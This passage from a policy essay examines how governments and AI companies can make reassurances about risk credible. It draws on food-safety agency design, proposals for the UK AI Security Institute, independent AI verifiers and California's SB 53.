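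But the committee could have prevented most of the harm without hiding or softening anything. It could have given the absolute risk, mentioned that pregnancy carries a greater risk of clots than either type of pill, and made sure that doctors had the letter first. The comparison with pregnancy would have calmed many women, and it was the fact they most needed to make a decision. A press officer would have improved the warning by asking the committee how women would react and then asking for better numbers, but would only have made it vaguer by asking for it to sound less serious without those numbers.

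### Worry and trust over AI

Anyone trying to reassure the public about AI has a worried and distrustful audience. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Pew study published that April, 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. More than half of the AI experts in the same study shared each of these doubts, so the public's distrust should not be put down to ignorance.

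In a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. And 88% thought it important that the government or regulators should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. People don't always know what would change their minds, but this answer resembles that of Slovic's students, who gained most trust from a board that could close the power plant.

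Experiments on messages about AI have tested alarming messages more than reassuring ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines warned that AI might cause a catastrophe, and others described its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. This weakens the argument that extreme risks should be played down because they distract people from present ones.

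Those headlines came from the news, though, and nobody in the experiments read a calming statement from a government institute. Nobody seems to have repeated Petersen's comparison of vague and open official messages for AI. Vaccines are an imperfect guide, because a person who distrusts the official message can refuse a vaccine but can't do much about a frontier model. Sandman's theory suggests this lack of control would make people angrier, and so harder to reassure.

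### When calming words are warranted

Officials who know that a fear is mistaken should tell people so. The women who gave up the pill needed to know how small the risk was. At Three Mile Island in 1979, people needed to know that the hydrogen bubble could not explode. In both cases the evidence was strong enough that the truth was unlikely to turn out much worse than the assurance. The evidence at L'Aquila was not that strong, because no method could have ruled out an earthquake that week.

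Strong evidence does little for listeners who never see it. People told "the risk is low" have to trust the speaker, whereas people told "two women in 7,000, compared with one in 7,000" can judge for themselves. The experiments suggest that giving a range as well would hardly reduce trust in the speaker. An assurance should also state its limits, such as which people and which dangers it covers. The US Environmental Protection Agency left such limits out of its statement about New York's air.

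People who distrust a speaker will also distrust the speaker's numbers, so someone else has to be able to check them. A water company can invite its angriest customer to choose the laboratory that tests its water. Checking is harder when the evidence is secret, as with the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. A company can still show its data to outside experts it did not choose and let them publish their conclusion. If it can't do that, it would do better to describe the precautions it is taking than to tell people not to worry.

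## Separating the two jobs, and the alternatives

People may believe a reassuring statement they would otherwise distrust if they know its writers were free to publish more alarming findings. After BSE and other food scares, several governments tried to give their food scientists that freedom by moving them into new bodies. AI reformers now propose similar moves, along with smaller changes that need no new institution.

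### Four food-safety designs

The British Parliament created the Food Standards Agency through the Food Standards Act 1999, and the agency opened in April 2000. Its main objective is to protect public health from food risks and to protect consumers' other interests in food. It has no duty to help farmers or to keep people confident in British food. The agency is only partly an example of functional separation, because the reform took promotion away from the assessors but left much of risk management with them. Its committees assess risks, its board decides what to advise, and its staff tell the public.

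Section 19 of the act lets the agency publish its advice to ministers. The agency must consider confidentiality first, and other laws can forbid publication, but it doesn't need a minister's consent. A minister who wants to ignore the agency's advice must therefore expect the public to read it. AISI has no such statutory right, and its letter to Andy Burnham became public at his request.

Ministers kept other kinds of influence over the food agency, including a say in who sits on its board. In 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy in England from the agency to the Department of Health, though the agency could still publish whatever it liked about food safety.

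The European Union separated the jobs more fully. Under its 2002 food law, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks, while the European Commission and the member states decide what to do about them. EFSA must publish its panels' opinions, including any minority opinions, as soon as the panels adopt them. It can also speak to the public on its own initiative.

Under the law's preamble, EFSA should be an independent source of advice "in order to improve consumer confidence", though the article on EFSA's mission does not include this aim. Amendments made in 2019, which took effect in March 2021, added confidence to the main text. One of their goals for risk communication is to help people understand how the system works "so as to enhance confidence in its outcome". This is more worrying than aiming for confidence in the process, because an outcome can be wrong. But it is at most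 a weak duty to reassure, because people are meant to gain that confidence by understanding the system, and another goal is to explain scientific disagreements.

The 2019 rules also address companies' ability to choose which evidence an assessor sees. Suppose a harmful additive has a 30% chance of passing any one safety study. A company that runs five studies in private has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵), and could submit only a study that passed. Companies must now notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application before the work starts. If they later leave one out without a good reason, EFSA can treat the application as invalid. The Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies in cases of serious scientific controversy.

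Germany split its federal consumer-health institute in November 2002. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment assesses risks and explains them to the public, and a separate federal office handles much of the risk management. The ministry that oversees the institute is also responsible for agriculture, but by law it can't tell the institute what to conclude. This law protects the institute from ministers more than from manufacturers. In 2019 two researchers hired by members of the European Parliament found that the institute had copied long passages from the manufacturers' application into its assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. The institute replied that assessors commonly adopt an applicant's text once they have checked it.

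Japan put its Food Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office in July 2003, outside the health and agriculture ministries that manage food risks. The commission could publish its finding on young cattle but could not make local governments act on it.

| Body | Who assesses | Who decides | Who tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food Standards Agency (UK) | Its committees and staff | The agency on its own advice; ministers on new law | The agency |
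| EFSA (EU) | Its expert panels and staff | The Commission and member states | EFSA on risks; the Commission on its decisions |
| Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (Germany) | Its own staff | The ministry and a separate federal office | The institute on risks; the others on their decisions |
| Food Safety Commission (Japan) | Its members and expert committees | The health and agriculture ministries | The commission and both ministries |

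### Why an American committee preferred a distinction to a split

In the early 1980s some American industry groups wanted Congress to take risk assessment away from regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency and give it to a central scientific body. They thought the regulators exaggerated risks to justify strict rules. A committee of the US National Research Council examined the idea in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) and advised against it.

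The committee did want agencies to keep a conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. It recommended that they write down each assessment before a major decision, let the public see it, have outside scientists review it, and follow common guidelines on what to assume when data are missing.

The committee opposed separate institutions partly because assessors can't avoid policy choices. If a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, someone has to assume what it does to people at low doses, and the data usually fit several assumptions. Moving the assessors to a separate institution doesn't remove that choice. The committee also thought that assessors and managers needed to talk to each other. A detached institute could spend a year estimating the danger of a solvent when the manager needed to know which of two solvents was safer.

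The BSE case supports the first of these points. Sir Richard Southwood's working party was made up of outsiders, and they still softened their warning about vaccines. But the committee worried mainly about regulators who were too strict, and said less about a minister who wants good news. Its remedies would help in that case too, since investigators could compare the press release with a written assessment from before the decision.

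### When governments split agencies

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan compared American regulators that also have other jobs with those that only regulate. The regulators with other jobs had lower performance ratings on average, which fits the usual lesson that governments should split them up. But legislators may give several jobs to agencies whose work is difficult anyway, so the lower average alone doesn't show that a split would help.

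Carrigan's main case was the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore oilfields, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. After the Deepwater Horizon rig explosion killed 11 people in April 2010, many critics said the agency had been lenient with drillers to protect that revenue. Carrigan found that the revenue staff and the safety staff already worked largely apart. He attributed the weak oversight more to Congress and successive presidents, who wanted more oil produced at home.

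The Department of the Interior split the agency into three anyway. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing faults in its oversight. The case suggests that splitting an agency does little when the pressure comes from above both parts. Moving AISI out of its department, for example, would not stop a prime minister from wanting growth.

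Evidence on trust is limited. In surveys for EFSA, the share of Europeans who trusted EU institutions for information on food risks rose from about 58% in 2019 to about 66% in 2022, and the new transparency rules took effect between those dates. But trust in national authorities also rose, from about 60% to 66%, as did trust in farmers, so the rules can't account for much of the rise.

Nobody seems to have measured whether separated assessors are more accurate. A dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some food packaging, shows why that would be hard. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its safe daily intake for the chemical to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times lower than before. Germany's risk institute published a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. Both bodies are separate from risk managers, yet at least one of their limits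 must be far from the best answer. Still, EFSA was free to publish an alarming finding, and EU law required the two bodies to explain their disagreement publicly.

Separation also has drawbacks. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972, and its reports were independent and widely respected. In 1995 a new majority that wanted to cut spending stopped funding it. An assessor inside a ministry has a minister to defend its budget, but is then indebted to that minister.

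### Smaller changes

A government can reduce several distortions without creating a new body. The table lists each remedy, the distortion it addresses, and a way a determined official could evade the remedy.

| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed publication dates | Disclosure: late findings | Publish on time in vague words |
| A right to publish without ministerial consent | Disclosure: findings withheld or reworded | Appoint a director who won't use the right |
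| Limits on who sees results early | Disclosure: rewording and prepared spin | Tell staff before the work starts which result would be welcome |
| Recorded dissent | Assessment: doubts lost from the final text | Choose experts who already agree |
| Outside replication | Assessment: weak tests and generous assumptions | Refuse access to the data or the model |
| Whistleblower protection | All three, including studies that managers blocked | Leave nothing in writing |
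| A public list of proposed, refused and stopped studies | Research agenda: questions that nobody pursues | Discourage staff from proposing them |

The UK's Office for National Statistics announces release dates in advance and publishes at a set time, whether the news is good or bad. Ministers and their advisers could see many figures up to 24 hours early until the office ended the practice in July 2017. Alexander Kurov and colleagues, who study financial markets, found signs that some traders had known British figures before their release, and that these signs faded after the change. This is evidence about leaks rather than spin, but ministers who haven't seen a figure also can't prepare a soothing account of it.

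A body that tests AI could promise to publish something within, say, 60 days of a model's release. If some of its findings posed an information hazard, it could still keep the promise by publishing what was safe, saying that it had withheld something, and giving the reason. Readers would still have to trust the explanation, but an inspector with security clearance could check it later.

Dissent is easy to record and can be very informative. If seven experts rate a risk "low" and three rate it "high", a committee that publishes only "low" reports its majority view accurately but leaves out the split, which is the most useful fact about its confidence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for disputes between AI companies and their testers. The company could respond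 to a bad finding, fix the fault and ask for a retest, but any unresolved disagreement would stay visible in the record.

Whistleblowers can provide the drafts, emails and recollections that reveal a motive, and none of the other remedies can do this reliably. Whistleblowers need protection, as the retaliation against chemists at the US Environmental Protection Agency shows. In October 2026 British MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI appeared at the same session, on a panel with senior government officials.

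In a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request to meet the institute had been confirmed only that week. The institute was dealing with serious incidents that summer, so the delay may have been innocent. If its directors had to answer Parliament's invitations within a set time, nobody would have to guess the reason for a delay like this.

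### Putting AISI in law

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. Radmore reports in *Government responds on governance of AI* that the government also agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing. Its later statements were less definite. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), then a technology minister, spoke of AI's economic benefits and said regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd of Effra (2025) answered a similar question in the Lords that October by describing the institute's research.

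By October 2026 the government had introduced no bill on the promised rules, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The government had taken powers to make some AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to MPs in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

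"Statutory footing" could mean several things. An act could fix the institute's mission, protect its director from dismissal and let it publish without a minister's consent. It could also let the institute demand models and documents from companies, or even stop a release. The right to publish would do the most to prevent findings from being softened or delayed, while access to models and documents would help reduce weak assessments and gaps in research. Stopping a release is risk management, and the institute would have to defend its own decisions if it had that power.

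In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee kept that distinction fairly clear. It wanted powers to demand access and to restrict or halt deployment, but it left decisions about acceptable risk to a government accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers. It also asked for independent verification of safety claims and for definitions of the harms and risks that society will accept. Without them, a company or minister can decide what "acceptable" means after seeing the results.

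The committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and asked for a strategy to "maximise public trust". The forecast may be right, but making public trust a statutory objective for the institute would be a mistake, because it would create a duty to reassure that isn't in AISI's present description of itself. The Food Standards Agency's objective of protecting people is a better model.

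A rival design would combine the jobs again. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. One advantage is that people would know whom to blame when something went wrong. But a regulator that had allowed a model onto the market might be slow to publish a test showing that it should not have. If Parliament chose this design, it could at least give the regulator's testers their own right to publish.

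### Would legal powers cost the institute its access?

Some people fear that companies would give AISI access to fewer unreleased models if it could punish them. Engineers who talk freely to fellow researchers may bring a lawyer to a meeting with a regulator, and the lawyer will hand over only what the law requires. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

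This fear is mainly a reason not to make the institute an enforcer. It is a much weaker objection to giving the institute a fixed mission or a right to publish, although a company might worry about publication if the law did not protect its trade secrets. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has the legal power to demand evidence, and airlines and manufacturers still routinely lend it their engineers. But it can't fine anyone, and courts can't admit its reports in lawsuits for damages.

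Voluntary access has also proved less dependable than its defenders hoped. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had not been given new powers, so new powers can't have caused the loss of access.

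A British law might not have prevented it either. The companies are American and would probably obey Washington if its demands conflicted with London's. A legal duty would still give them a reason to object, and Britain could delay their sales to British customers.

The government has since moved towards compulsory inspection. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power could stop companies from choosing which models the state examines. It would not stop a minister from keeping a frightening result quiet, so it also needs a rule on publication.

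In May 2024, MPs suggested a simpler measure, in which the government would publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, according to Wired-Gov. This would need no new powers over companies. People could also tell whether official silence about a model meant that it had passed its tests or that nobody had been able to run any.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. Among other things, they suggest that it help British companies that test and certify AI, an industry the government estimates could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate. They don't discuss the risk that this would give AISI an industry to promote. If AISI then publicly reported that commercial certificates were unreliable, it would hurt the companies it was meant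 to help.

### Private verifiers

Several American states have turned to independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies, usually private, that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 under which such bodies can earn an official designation, but companies don't have to use one. An Illinois law requires the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. That department also wants American AI to dominate world markets, so it would be an awkward choice to license the assessors.

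A private verifier doesn't answer to a minister, but it may be paid by the companies it assesses, as credit-rating agencies are. Kalkar and colleagues report that frontier companies mostly control what outsiders assess, who does the work and what the public learns. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, but tension soon arose over publishing the findings. A Connecticut pilot scheme lets a verified company use its status as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives companies a financial reason to choose whichever verifier grants that status most easily.

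Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors, and standard contracts to prevent such shopping around. Kalkar and colleagues would also separate the payer from the evaluator. They describe a fund with a protected reserve that pays for a second panel when a company disputes a finding.

Their evaluation procedure addresses several distortions. The verifier writes down its question, methods and required evidence before testing, and explains any later change. Its report separates what passed, what failed and what it could not assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid result, so a company gains nothing by withholding documents. Every evaluation ends with a public statement of its scope, result and limits, a format that would have greatly changed the EPA's 2001 statement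 about New York's air.

Even a good audit supports only modest reassurance for now. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the lowest level at best. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out being deceived by the company about something important, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. A badge that said "independently audited" without giving the level would encourage people to assume more assurance than the audit provided.

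Verifiers may also share blind spots with the companies they check. The pool of qualified people is small, and many of them know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. Their shared outlook could make them too lenient or too alarmed. It could also narrow the research agenda, because most of the new laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to study ordinary uses as well, such as software that screens job applicants. They would let lawmakers decide which risks deserve regulation.

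### Making false reassurance costly

In the economists' models, a calm message is hard to believe because the speaker faces no consequences for a false one. California has tried to create some. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, under the motto "trust but verify". They too hoped good policy could "assuage the concerns of those most worried about the risks", but by checking companies' claims rather than repeating them.

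Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that September, and it took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

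A company would probably break this rule if it told the public its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when its own staff had written that they could not rule this out. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research probably would not break the rule, since the company's central estimate was just below a doubling. The law therefore prohibits clear over-reassurance but allows generous readings near a threshold. It applies equally to false alarms, which a company might raise to make its product seem powerful or to burden smaller rivals.

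Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The law counts a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies and a much smaller share for the largest. Bad publicity might hurt them more than the penalty. The ban also doesn't cover public bodies, so a minister or a government testing centre could make the same false statement without violating it.

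SB 53 limits how far a company can protect itself by saying nothing. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new frontier models. If they black out part of a required document, for example to protect security, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as possible, and keep the full version for five years so that an investigator can compare the two. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a danger.

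The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims by companies anywhere in the country. Its long-standing advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This is close to a legal ban on over-reassurance, because the FTC judges a claim by the evidence the company had at the time.

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency has not announced any finding that either company misled the public.

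The FTC's position is not ideal, because its chairman helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump asked to keep America ahead in AI. An inquiry can also discourage the candour it is meant to protect. Anthropic gave investigators something to ask about by disclosing its test incidents. If the agency questions only companies that report their failures, others will learn to search less thoroughly. It could avoid this by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, and by asking companies that have reported nothing how hard they looked for failures.
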